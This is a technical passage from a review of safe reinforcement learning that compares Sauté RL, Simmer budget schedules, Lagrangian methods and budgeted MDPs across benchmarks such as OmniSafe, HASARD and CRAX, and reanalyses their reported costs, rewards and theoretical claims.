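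Sauté PPO has a mean cost within the limit on six of the eight navigation tasks, compared with three for the Lagrangian method. But Sauté RL is meant to keep every cost within the limit, not just the mean. On Point Goal 1, Sauté PPO has a mean cost of 20.0 with a standard deviation of 21.9. Costs that all lay between 0 and the limit of 25 couldn't be that spread out, so some must have exceeded the limit. The same reasoning, together with the means that exceed the limit, shows violations on at least six of the eight tasks for Sauté PPO and at least five for Sauté TRPO.

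The agents were often overcautious too. On all four Button tasks, both Sauté versions and both Simmer versions had negative rewards, while ordinary PPO earned between 17 and 27. The Lagrangian methods didn't do well either, but Lagrangian TRPO reached rewards of 6.9 and 5.4 on the two Point versions, with costs of 31.2 and 25.1. On the Car versions, Sauté PPO had negative rewards and still incurred costs around twice the limit.

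Early termination has the highest reward of the PPO methods in the table on all eight navigation tasks, with no mean cost above 25. On five tasks its cost is exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0, which suggests that every measured episode ran until it used up the budget and then stopped. This solution works for a robot that can simply switch off but not for a car in traffic, because the simulation ends without showing what would have happened next.

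OmniSafe's code may cause part of the gap between these results and the original ones. For example, it penalizes an agent that uses exactly its whole budget. The benchmark doesn't separate the effects of the code from the effects of random hazards.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the same Sauté PPO means and standard deviations as OmniSafe for the five velocity tasks it covers, so its table is not an independent replication. Yu and colleagues did rerun Lagrangian PPO on Ant and Walker, where its mean cost exceeded the limit in about 40% of the logged training updates, so a single figure from the end of training can depend on when training stopped.

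### Hazards that the agent can always avoid

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a different benchmark, designed so that costs are always avoidable and random hazards cannot make the budget impossible to keep. It has six tasks in the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees only the game's images, and every episode starts from a random configuration. In Precipice Plunge, for example, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave and incurs costs for damage from falls, but there is a safe way down. The budget is 5 in three of the tasks and 50 in the other three.

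Mean cost was within budget in 7 of the 18 combinations of task and level for Sauté PPO, 3 for Lagrangian PPO and 9 for PID Lagrangian. Counting successes alone is unfair to the Lagrangian methods, which aim for a mean right at the limit and often end up slightly above it. PID Lagrangian never exceeded the budget by more than 5%, and all but one of Lagrangian PPO's overshoots were below 15%. Sauté PPO's overshoots ranged from 24% to 750%, the largest being on the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, where its mean cost was 424 against a budget of 50.

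In the seven combinations where it did keep its mean within budget, it earned 17% to 91% less than the PID method. These are some examples, with reward first and cost second:

| Task and level | Budget | Sauté PPO | PID Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice Plunge 1 | 50 | 241.4, 424.4 | 231.5, 43.9 |
| Volcanic Venture 3 | 50 | 18.9, 246.8 | 25.8, 49.0 |
| Armament Burden 1 | 50 | 2.3, 32.9 | 9.0, 49.8 |
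| Remedy Rush 3 | 5 | 1.2, 3.5 | 13.5, 5.1 |
| Collateral Damage 2 | 5 | 6.4, 3.2 | 27.2, 5.1 |

Agents trained with this method therefore took too much risk in some tasks and too little in others. Using the same penalty size for tasks with very different rewards could explain this. Limited vision may also contribute. The theorem that the physical state and the remaining safety budget are enough to choose optimal actions assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but in Doom much of it is out of view.

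### A setting that switches the constraint off

The worst result for Sauté RL comes from the CRAX benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and a limit of 25 on the mean cost. Sauté PPO was safe in 25% of the 24 combinations of task and level. Lagrangian PPO was safe in 96%, though often with low rewards, and its PID version in 79%. Three of Sauté PPO's six safe results come from tasks where unconstrained PPO also stayed within the limit. The other three are from Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm must reach a target while avoiding hazards. On the easiest level of that task, Sauté PPO had the highest reward of any safe method.

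The result reflects the settings more than the method. CRAX applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step to costs in the balance, whereas Sootla and colleagues used no discounting. If the benchmark takes 25 as the discounted budget, the balance never falls while the agent incurs at most $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$ per step. The agent could then incur a total of 250 over 1,000 steps, ten times the limit CRAX uses to judge safety. On the first level of Point Goal, ordinary PPO's cost is about 100, which would never use up the budget if spread evenly over the episode, and Sauté PPO's cost is 94. On the first level of Humanoid Velocity, ordinary PPO incurs well over 0.25 per step, while Sauté PPO incurs 480 over up to 2,000 steps, or 0.24 per step, just below the 0.25 threshold.

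Tomilin and colleagues varied the discount and the penalty on the first level of three tasks, with three seeds each:

| Setting | Point Goal: reward, cost | Point Push: reward, cost | Reacher Reach: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.95, penalty 1 | 36.9, 99.8 | 54.7, 84.5 | 194.4, 102.2 |
| Discount 0.99, penalty 1 (default) | 34.6, 93.6 | 16.6, 48.4 | 24.8, 12.1 |
| Discount 0.999, penalty 1 | −0.6, 0.2 | −5.1, 4.0 | 34.4, 11.4 |
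| Discount 0.99, penalty 5 | 20.1, 92.8 | −12.4, 7.6 | −27.7, 8.8 |
| Discount 0.99, penalty 20 | −11.2, 12.2 | −26.4, 4.5 | −135.3, 7.9 |

With a discount of 0.999, a steady cost is allowed to total only about 25 over 1,000 steps, and the agents stay well within that limit. But on Point Goal they stop doing the task, with a cost of 0.2 and a reward just below zero, while Lagrangian PPO earned a reward of about 34 at a cost just under 25. None of the five settings combined a safe cost with a useful reward on either Point task. The sweep doesn't include a discount of exactly 1, so it doesn't show how the original version would have performed.

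The rewards in the table probably understate what the agents achieved. The reward formula for Reacher Reach has no negative terms, so a total of −135 most likely includes the penalties for exceeding the safety budget, which Sootla and colleagues leave out.

The sweep's three seeds are also very few. Sauté PPO earned 176.6 on Reacher Reach at a cost of 6.2 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds, but only 24.8 at a cost of 12.1 in the sweep, with nominally the same default settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds to measure how much such results vary. On average, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% of the mean in each direction with three seeds and 22% with five, the number used in most of the experiments above. Differences of 5% or 10% between methods in a single task are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

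### A comparison on equal terms

The original experiments compare methods on individual trajectories, which favours Sauté RL. The later benchmarks use the mean cost, which puts Sauté RL at a disadvantage in reward because it has to meet the stricter constraint of keeping every trajectory within the budget. A mean above the budget fails both standards. A fairer test would set an acceptable violation rate, tune each method to meet it and then compare rewards.

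To make violations rarer with a Lagrangian method, one has to lower the budget it trains with. On Sootla and colleagues' Point task, if each trip through the hazard costs about 52, a mean cost of 20 allows violations in 38% of episodes. A mean of 0.52 allows them in 1%, and 0.19, the mean that Sauté TRPO reached, allows them in about 0.4%. Sootla and colleagues didn't try Lagrangian TRPO with a budget that low, so we don't know whether its return would have been higher or lower than Sauté TRPO's 2.77.

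Lagrangian methods can follow a moderately tighter limit. In CRAX, Lagrangian PPO adapted to limits of 15, 25 and 35 on every task, although tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. Lagrangian PPO also adjusted to different budgets in the Doom tasks. *SGPC* (2026) tests Lagrangian and PID versions of two off-policy algorithms with limits of 25, 15 and 5, but includes no method whose agent observes the remaining budget.

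*SB-TRPO* (2025) comes closest to an equal test of average-cost and almost-sure methods. It gives every baseline a cost limit of 0 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports both the reward and the probability that an episode is safe. Because costs are never negative, the mean can be zero only if almost every episode has zero cost, so both kinds of method have the same target. However, tracking the remaining budget isn't useful when the limit is 0, because the agent has no budget to manage, and Sauté RL's normalisation would divide by zero.

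Measuring the effect of observing the remaining budget would require a positive budget and four agents: a Lagrangian agent with a tightened limit and an agent with the Sauté penalty, each with and without the remaining budget in its observations. Sootla and colleagues' ablation covers only the two agents with the penalty, on the pendulum tasks, where observing the remaining budget mattered when starting positions varied. Random hazards make the accumulated cost vary even more between episodes, so observing the remaining budget should help more in those tasks if the agent can learn to use it.

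## Violations during training and scheduled budgets

Sauté RL's theorems describe an optimal policy, which the agent reaches only at the end of training, if ever. Until then, it learns where the hazards are mostly by running into them, which is harmless in a simulator but causes damage when a robot learns in the real world. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues accept that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment will almost certainly exceed its safety budget while it learns, and they try to make violations rarer. Their method, Simmer (short for "safe policy improvement"), begins training with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it.

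### A budget that starts strict

In the augmented MDP, the safety budget is the starting value of $z$. Changing it between episodes therefore doesn't change the transitions, the reward function or the network, provided that $z$ is always normalised by the same constant. Some of what the agent has learned also carries over. If the budget rises from 10 to 15, $z$ returns to the range seen in earlier training once the agent has used 5.

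Sootla and colleagues describe the method as two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary safe reinforcement learning with the current budget $d_k$, where $k$ counts training epochs:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat g(z_T) \ge 0, \quad z_0 = d_k.$$

Here $\hat g$ summarises the leftover budgets in the latest batch of episodes. It is their mean for an average-cost constraint and the worst of them for an almost-sure constraint. The algorithm makes only one epoch of updates on this problem before the budget may change. The outer problem chooses the changes $u_k$:

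$$\max_{u_k \in [-\delta_d,\, \delta_d]} \; -\sum_k \max\big(0,\, -\hat g_k^{\text{target}}\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_k + u_k,\; d_{\text{start}},\; d_{\text{target}}\big),$$

with $d_0 = d_{\text{start}}$. The clip function keeps the budget between its starting value and its final target, and $\hat g_k^{\text{target}}$ is the leftover measured against the target. If the current budget is 10 and the target is 25, an episode that costs 20 breaks the inner constraint but does not count against the schedule.

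As stated, the outer problem contains no reward, so if stricter budgets always lead to lower costs, the best schedule is never to relax the budget, which is unhelpful. Sootla and colleagues use two simple rules instead of trying to solve the problem exactly, because its state is the agent's whole learning progress, which they can observe only through a few noisy statistics. Both rules push the budget up when costs are low.

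The case for starting with a low budget is empirical. Sootla and colleagues noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, and they suspect that the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe under a low budget. This is plausible because a lower budget penalises early episodes more heavily. If early episodes cost about 20, Sauté RL penalises all of them under a budget of 10 and none under a budget of 30. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier grows in proportion to the cost above the budget. If early episodes cost 60, that excess is 50 under a budget of 10 and 35 under a budget of 25, so the multiplier initially grows about 40% faster under the lower budget.

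Starting with a strict budget also has risks. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* warns that heavy penalties for early violations can trap agents in local optima, because the agents stop exploring risky regions where the reward is high. If the starting budget is below the minimal budget, no policy is guaranteed to avoid the penalty. Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule.

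### Two rules for changing the budget

PI Simmer uses the proportional and integral terms of a PID controller, but to adjust the budget and not a Lagrange multiplier. The user supplies a schedule of reference budgets $d_k^{\text{ref}}$. After each epoch, the controller compares the reference with the measured cost $c_k$ and smooths the difference:

$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - c_k, \qquad w_k = (1-\tau)\,w_{k-1} + \tau e_k.$$

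It then computes a change and limits its size:

$$u_k^{\text{raw}} = K_P w_k + K_I \sum_{i=k-m}^{k} w_i + K_{\text{aw}}\big(u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}\big), \qquad u_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(u_k^{\text{raw}}, -\delta_d, \delta_d\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + u_k.$$

The sum covers at most the last $m$ epochs. The term with $K_{\text{aw}}$ prevents wind-up. When the limit $\delta_d$ cuts off a large change, the sum of past errors can keep growing and hold the controller at the limit, so this term feeds the part that was cut off back into the next change.

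For the pendulum, Sootla and colleagues set $K_P = 0.01$, $K_I = 0.005$ and $\tau = 0.995$, so there is almost no smoothing. Suppose the reference is 20 and the cost has been 12 for ten epochs. The error is 8, so the budget rises by about $0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48$. If the cost then jumps to 40, the new error is $-20$, but the last eleven errors still sum to 60. The budget therefore rises again, by about $-0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10$, even though the cost exceeded the reference. This fits an ablation in which large values of $K_I$ made the controller worse at reacting to violations. The printed rule also lacks the cap at $d_{\text{target}}$ that appears in the outer problem. Without it, the budget would rise indefinitely for an agent that always stays below the reference.

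Q Simmer needs only a list of budget levels, not the times at which to switch between them. It treats the levels as the states of a small decision problem with three actions: move down one level, stay, or move up one level. The reward depends on how the largest episode cost compares with the current budget, for some threshold $\delta$:

| Largest cost in the epoch | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
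|---|---|---|---|
| At least $\delta$ above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Within $\delta$ of the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least $\delta$ below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each level and action with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\big(r + \max_b Q(s',b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, set to 0.05. It picks the action with the highest value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

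This update has no discount factor, so the values never converge. At the top level, each safe epoch adds 0.05 to the value of staying there, and each unsafe epoch subtracts 0.05. After 200 safe epochs, the value has risen by 10, and it could take many unsafe epochs before lowering the budget has a higher value. Sootla and colleagues found that high learning rates worked best and suggest that fast forgetting may be the reason.

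Both rules adapt while the agent learns its task. Sootla and colleagues contrast this with an earlier curriculum method by Turchetta and colleagues (2020), in which a teacher trained in advance decides when to move the learner away from danger. They prefer the teacher when its policy can transfer from another task, and Simmer when little is known beforehand.

### What the schedules changed

The first test used the swing-up pendulum with an almost-sure constraint. Both versions of Simmer had considerably fewer trajectories over budget during training than the baseline, Sauté PPO with a fixed budget, although some violations remained. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer in these runs, but it had an advantage because its schedule already contained sensible switching times.

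Neither version removed the burst of violations at the start of training. A lower starting budget made the burst smaller, but the agent's first episodes come from an untrained policy, which no budget can influence before the first update. In the larger Safety Gym experiments, the first update came after 53,248 steps, or about 53 episodes of 1,000 steps.

Those experiments covered six tasks with average-cost constraints. A Point or Car robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The budget went up from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, once every 200 epochs, with neither of the two rules in control. Sootla and colleagues added this schedule and the remaining budget to the PID Lagrangian method and compared the result with the plain PID version at a fixed budget of 25. Each entry below gives the Simmer version first:

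| Task | Final return | Final cost | Cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.2, 26.2 | 24.6, 25.6 | 17.7, 25.1 |
| Point Button | 10.4, 10.5 | 24.4, 24.0 | 18.3, 25.6 |
| Point Push | 10.3, 10.5 | 25.9, 23.6 | 17.7, 22.8 |
| Car Goal | 24.0, 27.5 | 25.3, 22.7 | 17.8, 25.5 |
| Car Button | 1.9, 1.1 | 26.0, 25.0 | 18.1, 25.5 |
| Car Push | 8.0, 6.7 | 17.6, 19.4 | 14.4, 20.1 |

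Simmer reduced the safety cost of training by 22% to 30%, mostly because its schedule gave the agent a lower average budget. With equal time at each of the four levels, that average is 17.5, and the Simmer agent's cost per 1,000 steps was close to it on five of the six tasks. The plain PID agent had a budget of 25, and its cost was close to that on four tasks. The table therefore doesn't show that a schedule helps an agent keep to its current budget.

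The results with Simmer show that an agent can spend most of its training under stricter budgets and still perform about as well at the end. Returns were slightly lower with Simmer on three tasks, 13% lower on Car Goal, and higher on Car Button and Car Push. Its final safety cost was lower on only two tasks, and most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, although Sootla and colleagues say that Simmer generally had lower safety costs. The improvement in stability is clearer, since the standard deviation of the final cost was 10% to 29% smaller with Simmer on all six tasks. Sootla and colleagues tuned the proportional gain separately for each method, and Simmer's was two to ten times as large on three tasks, which would itself damp oscillations. But the standard deviation was also smaller on the three tasks where the gains were equal.

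Results on Point Push remained noisy for both methods. Some training runs reached a return of about 15 and others only about 5, although each learning curve looked stable. Sootla and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in local optima.

Scheduling the budget lengthens training because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. In the Safety Gym schedule, the agent first receives its full budget after 600 epochs, or about 32 million steps. Safety cost per step is therefore a misleading measure of the savings if one method needs more steps. On Point Goal, a plain PID agent that could stop after 70% as many steps as Simmer would have incurred the same total cost.

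### Does an average limit need the remaining budget?

The Simmer agents in the table also observed their remaining budget, and the plain PID agents did not. Sootla and colleagues tested the effect of this difference separately on two simpler tasks with average-cost constraints. On the pendulum, a standard Lagrangian PPO agent had trouble converging. When it also observed the remaining budget, with the same settings, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit, so it didn't need a schedule. In a navigation task with a large fixed hazard in front of the goal, adding the remaining budget to the PID agent's observations made training more stable and the resulting policies safer.

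They conclude that "the optimal policy must depend on this information to achieve safe performance", but elsewhere they say, more carefully, that some problems don't require it. Their supporting example is the robot with two crossing routes through a hazard, each safe on its own. But if the robot always starts in the same place and nothing is random, it can follow one route every time. It then always reaches the crossing with the same amount of its safety budget used, so it doesn't need to observe that amount.

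The classical theorem that stationary randomised policies suffice for discounted average-cost problems also covers random environments. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) extends the existence of such optimal policies to a general class of state spaces, including continuous ones like a robot's position and speed. Sootla and colleagues also cite work in optimal control where the best policy depends on the remaining budget. This conflicts with the theorem less than it seems to, because a value function that covers every possible budget must take the budget as an input, but an optimal policy for one fixed budget may still be able to ignore how much is left.

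Their Safety Gym results also count against the strong version of the claim. The plain PID agents did not observe their remaining budget, but they finished with mean costs between 19.4 and 25.6, against a limit of 25, and with returns similar to Simmer's. PID agents in the Doom benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues also kept their mean cost at or near the limit. So an agent doesn't need to observe its remaining budget to meet an average limit, and the improvement on the two simpler tasks needs another explanation.

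### Possible explanations for the benefit

Sootla and colleagues' explanation is about credit assignment, meaning how the agent works out which actions caused a result. They argue that without the remaining budget in the state, the algorithm learns of a violation only after the episode, whereas with it the agent always knows how close it is to one. This delay does affect the Lagrange multiplier, which changes only between batches of episodes. But the agent already receives feedback about cost at every step, through the reward $r - \lambda l$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best it can still achieve depends on the physical state and the time left, not on past costs, so a perfect critic for this reward would ignore the remaining budget $z$.

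Jiang and colleagues make a related argument, that Lagrangian methods can't assign blame properly because they average the cost over all trajectories. They instead penalise only the trajectories that exceed the budget. Under this penalty, the agent needs to see its accumulated cost, because otherwise the same observation and action could lead to different rewards. This is a good reason to include the remaining budget in the agent's state when using such a penalty, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary Lagrangian reward.

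Seeing the remaining budget may also lower variance. An agent that can see it can incur less cost after a high-cost start, which narrows the spread of total costs and makes the mean easier to estimate. If episodes cost 0 or 50 with equal probability, the average over 53 of them has a standard error of about 3.4, and this noise affects the multiplier's updates. There would be no noise if every episode cost exactly 25. However, a Lagrangian objective rates two policies with the same mean return and mean cost equally, whatever their spread, so any reduction in variance would be incidental.

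The finite length of episodes may matter more. When an episode has a time limit, the best action can depend on the time left, and an agent that doesn't observe the time could estimate it roughly from its remaining budget. Suppose an agent must spend 5 steps crossing a hazard, at a safety cost of 1 per step, to reach a reward of 10. If it enters with only 3 steps left, it incurs a cost of 3 and gets no reward. An agent with no information about time can't tell whether it has enough steps left to cross, but an agent that sees it has little budget left can guess that the episode is probably far along. If the budget helps for this reason, adding the time step to the agent's observations should help at least as much. Sootla and colleagues don't report such a test.

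The form of the policy could also matter. The classical theorem allows any random choice of action, such as going left half the time and right half the time. Agents with continuous actions usually draw them from a single bell curve, so they can't make that choice without often going straight ahead. An agent that sees its budget could go left at some budget levels and right at others, with little randomness at each. The 2018 work on Borel state spaces finds that a class of problems doesn't need random policies, but the result requires transitions so noisy that no single next state has positive probability. A simulator with deterministic dynamics doesn't meet that condition.

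Part of the benefit may come from weak baselines. The Lagrangian PPO agent on the pendulum used mostly default settings, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could improve it. Both simpler comparisons used only three training runs per method.

Later work has not separated these explanations. Jiang and colleagues say that observing the accumulated cost is not sufficient for average-cost constraints. But their ablation doesn't directly test Sootla and colleagues' claim, because the version without a penalty kept the action filter and had no Lagrange multiplier. Yu and colleagues offer better support for the idea that extra state can help an agent learn, since they prove faster learning while assuming that some stationary policy is already optimal. However, their method changes the reward as well as the state, so the improvement comes from both.

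Some stricter kinds of average constraint do require memory. One is Ganguly and Ghosh's robust problem, where the limit must hold for every plausible set of transition probabilities. Another is in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026), where the expected future cost must stay within a limit after every possible history, not just at the start. In the paper's example, an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, then enters the same hall, where one action has a reward and a cost of 1. The expected future cost may be at most 0 from the first room and at most 1 from the second room or the hall. A policy that uses only the current location must never take the rewarding action, because the agent might have come from the first room, but a policy that also uses the starting room can take it in the half of episodes that start in the second.

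Neither room has any cost of its own, so the agent can't work out which room it came from using the cost spent so far, which is zero in both cases. A remaining budget would help only if it started at a different level in each room. Gan and Mandal instead let the agent carry two targets, the expected reward and the expected cost for the rest of the episode, and update both after every step. With this memory, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the policy may exceed the cost limits slightly. Without memory, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard.

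## One policy for many budgets

The safety budget for a task can change after training. A delivery robot might have a budget of 60 on most days and 40 when the building is full of visitors. An ordinary Lagrangian method trains a policy for one limit, so a new limit requires retraining. In Sauté RL the budget is the starting value of $z$, so an operator can change it without retraining the policy. In theory, one policy can be optimal for every starting budget, because the Bellman equation covers every pair of physical state and remaining budget, and a policy that is optimal at every pair is optimal wherever $z$ starts. In practice, a trained policy is likely to be good only at pairs similar to those that came up in training.

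### Changing the budget after training

Sootla and colleagues tested this, apparently on the double pendulum. They trained separate policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80, then ran the policies trained at 60 with budgets of 40 and 80. They also trained policies on budgets drawn uniformly between 5 and 100.

The policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as the policies trained for those budgets, but a few of their trajectories went over budget at both levels. The policies trained on random budgets were safer. Sootla and colleagues show these results as box plots without counting violations, so we can't compare violation rates. Their random budgets also cover almost everything that can happen in this task. With the first pole held upright, a budget of 5 lasts 10 steps and a budget of 100 lasts the whole episode.

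A policy trained with a budget of 60 has seen a balance of 40 many times, after spending the first 20, but it has never seen a balance of 80, so lowering the budget is a different test from raising it. In both tests, the wrapper must keep dividing by 60, so that $z$ starts at 0.67 for a budget of 40 or 1.33 for a budget of 80, and not at 1. The Simmer code in OmniSafe has a separate upper budget and computes the starting budget relative to it.

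Lowering the budget is easy in the pendulum task because the agent uses up its budget gradually while staying in nearly the same position. In the Point navigation task, at least 99% of Sauté TRPO's training episodes had no cost, so the remaining budget almost never changed from its starting value. That agent had hardly any data on what to do with half its budget left. This may not matter if it avoids the hazard at every budget, but it couldn't have learned when a larger budget makes a shortcut acceptable.

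### Budgets that the policy assigns

Budgeted MDPs are an older way to get one policy for all budgets, but they usually limit only the expected cost. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced them for online advertising. Each customer is a small MDP whose states describe how interested the customer is, and more intensive ads cost more. At each step the policy chooses an action $a$ and also a budget $\beta'(s')$ for every state that might follow. With $t$ steps to go, the best value for deterministic choices is

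$$V_t(s,\beta) = \max_{a,\,\beta'} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}\big(s', \beta'(s')\big) \Big]$$

subject to

$$l(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta'(s') \le \beta.$$

The action's cost plus the expected budget passed on to the next state must not exceed the current budget. One possible next state can therefore receive more than is actually left, if others receive less.

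Suppose an advertiser can spend 3 per customer on average. A first ad costs 2 and makes a quarter of customers interested. A second ad costs 4 and works only on customers who saw the first, bringing in 20 from each interested customer and 2 from each of the others. The best policy shows everyone the first ad, then passes on a budget of 4 for interested customers and 0 for the rest. Its average spending is $2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 3$ and its average revenue is 5.

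If actual spending reduces the budget instead, every customer has 1 left after the first ad. That is too little for the second ad, so an advertiser who must never spend more than 3 on anyone earns nothing. With assigned budgets, a quarter of the customers cost 6, twice the average limit. That is fine for a company's advertising spending, where only the total over many customers matters, but not for radiation doses, where the limit applies to each patient.

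Boutilier and Lu compared the two kinds of budget on 1,000 simulated customers. One policy uses assigned budgets. Another starts with the same allocation but, after each step, acts as if it had only the unspent part of that customer's budget. A third pools the unspent money of all customers and divides it among them again at every step. The table shows the value earned, net of spending:

| Total budget | Assigned budgets | Unspent budget per customer | Pooled and redivided |
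|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |

Assigned budgets earned two to three times as much as unspent budgets. In one run with an average of 10 per customer, 32.7% of customers cost more than 10, and 28.7% cost at least 15. The total over all customers varied much less, exceeding the overall budget in 13 of 30 trials by at most 11.7%. Redividing the pool kept the total within budget in all 100 trials with almost no loss of value. This method subtracts actual spending from the total and lets individual customers' shares change.

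The table overstates how much return is lost by enforcing a strict limit for each customer, because the second policy is just the policy for expected cost with a different budget fed into it, not the best policy for a strict limit. In the example with two ads, it would show the second ad to a random quarter of customers, whether interested or not, earning about 1.6 and still spending 6 on some customers. Boutilier and Lu mention that dynamic programming can compute the best policy for strict budgets, which would have been a fairer comparison.

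The gap also depends on the task. In a model with about 452,000 states, built from a real advertiser's data, the assigned and unspent budgets earned within 0.5% of each other. The ads in that model had little influence on what customers did, so it mattered less who received them. Redividing the pool earned 10% to 12% less than assigned budgets.

### Why the policy mixes two actions

With deterministic choices, the value of a state rises with the budget like a staircase, because extra money is useless until it pays for a better plan. Randomising between two plans fills in the steps. If the plans have expected costs $q_1 < \beta < q_2$, the policy chooses the second with probability

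$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1},$$

which makes the expected cost exactly $\beta$. With a budget of 1 for an interested customer, the advertiser shows the ad that costs 4 with probability 1/4 and earns 5 on average instead of nothing. The best value is then a concave function of the budget, made of straight segments when the number of steps is finite.

A policy generalises across budgets more easily when the value is concave in the budget. Linear interpolation between two budgets then never overestimates the value at a budget between them. An almost-sure constraint doesn't guarantee this, which makes it harder to learn one policy for many budgets. An agent with a budget of 1 would violate the constraint by spending 4 with probability 1/4, even though it would spend only 1 on average. A critic that had learned values of 0 and 20 at budgets of 0 and 4 might predict 5 at a budget of 1, where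 the true value is 0.

Even for the concave function, the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For an advertising model with only 15 states and 50 steps, the exact solution had 3,066 segments per state on average and took almost 18 minutes to compute. Removing nearly redundant points in all but the last five rounds cut this to 481 segments and 29 seconds. The largest error was 0.21, or 0.36% of the value at that point.

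### Learning to assign budgets

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm needs a known model with finitely many states. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, learn from samples instead. Their policy receives a budget $\beta$ and outputs an action $a$ together with a single next budget $\beta_a$. One network estimates both the future reward $Q_r$ and the future cost $Q_c$. Written as a pair $Q = (Q_r, Q_c)$, they satisfy the budgeted Bellman equation

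$$Q(s,a,\beta_a) = \begin{pmatrix} r(s,a) \\ l(s,a) \end{pmatrix} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{(a',\beta_{a'}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',\beta_a)} \big[ Q(s',a',\beta_{a'}) \big].$$

In an ordinary MDP, $\pi$ would take the action with the highest value. Here it solves a small constrained problem at every state and budget:

$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[Q_r(s,a,\beta_a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[Q_c(s,a,\beta_a)\big] \le \beta,$$

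where $\rho$ is a distribution over actions and next budgets, and the lowest cost breaks ties. If we plot each option's expected reward against its expected cost, the solution lies on the upper edge of the convex hull of these points. It is either a single option or a mix of two neighbouring ones.

Repeated updates are not guaranteed to converge to a solution of this equation. An ordinary Bellman update shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, but Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted update can enlarge it by any factor. Suppose two options have rewards of 0 and 1 and costs just below and just above the budget, at $\beta - \epsilon$ and $\beta + \epsilon$. The policy mixes them equally and earns 1/2. If both cost estimates rise by $\epsilon$, it can use only the first and earns 0, however small $\epsilon$ is. The updates did converge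 in their experiments. They conjecture that the updates converge when reward rises by less than $1/\gamma - 1$ per unit of cost, which is about 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Passing on a single budget is also a restriction that Boutilier and Lu's version doesn't have. In the two-ad example, the policy would pass on a budget of 4 for interested and uninterested customers alike, and would spend it on both. The best such a policy can do is show the first ad to half of all customers and the second to everyone in that half. It then spends 3 per customer but earns 3.25 instead of 5. Carrara and colleagues state that their policy is optimal from every state and budget, which can't be true in general if this example is right.

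They tested the method on three simulated tasks. The first has two corridors, a risky one with high rewards and high costs and a safe one with low rewards and no costs. An agent that explored only for reward collected nearly all its data in the risky corridor and did badly at low budgets. An agent that drew its starting budget uniformly at random, and explored with random actions that respected it, did well across the whole range of budgets. In a student paper, Colasurdo replaces the random budgets with schedules, arguing that random sampling leaves the balance between exploration and safety uncontrolled.

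In the second task, a spoken dialogue system fills in a form, for example to book a restaurant. It can ask by voice, which risks recognition errors, or have the user type on a keypad, which risks a hang-up. The system earns the reward for a correct form and incurs the cost if the user hangs up. In the third task, the agent drives on a two-lane road. It earns more reward by going faster, and the cost is the share of time it spends in the oncoming lane.

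In both tasks, a single budgeted policy did almost as well as a set of ten policies trained with different fixed Lagrange multipliers, and its results varied less between training runs. It stayed within every budget in the dialogue task. But when the driving agent had a budget of 0, it still spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimated costs. At a budget of 0, any such error matters, because a policy that wrongly predicts zero cost for a short overtaking manoeuvre will choose it every time.

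### A budget of interventions

A budget can also limit how often an agent acts. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, present LICRA, a method for tasks where each action has a cost, such as a transaction fee or wear on a machine. One policy decides whether to act at all, and another chooses the action. In the budgeted version, $z$ starts at the permitted number of interventions $n$ and follows

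$$z_{t+1} = z_t - g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the agent acts at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. As in Sauté RL, a fixed penalty replaces the reward once $z$ is negative.

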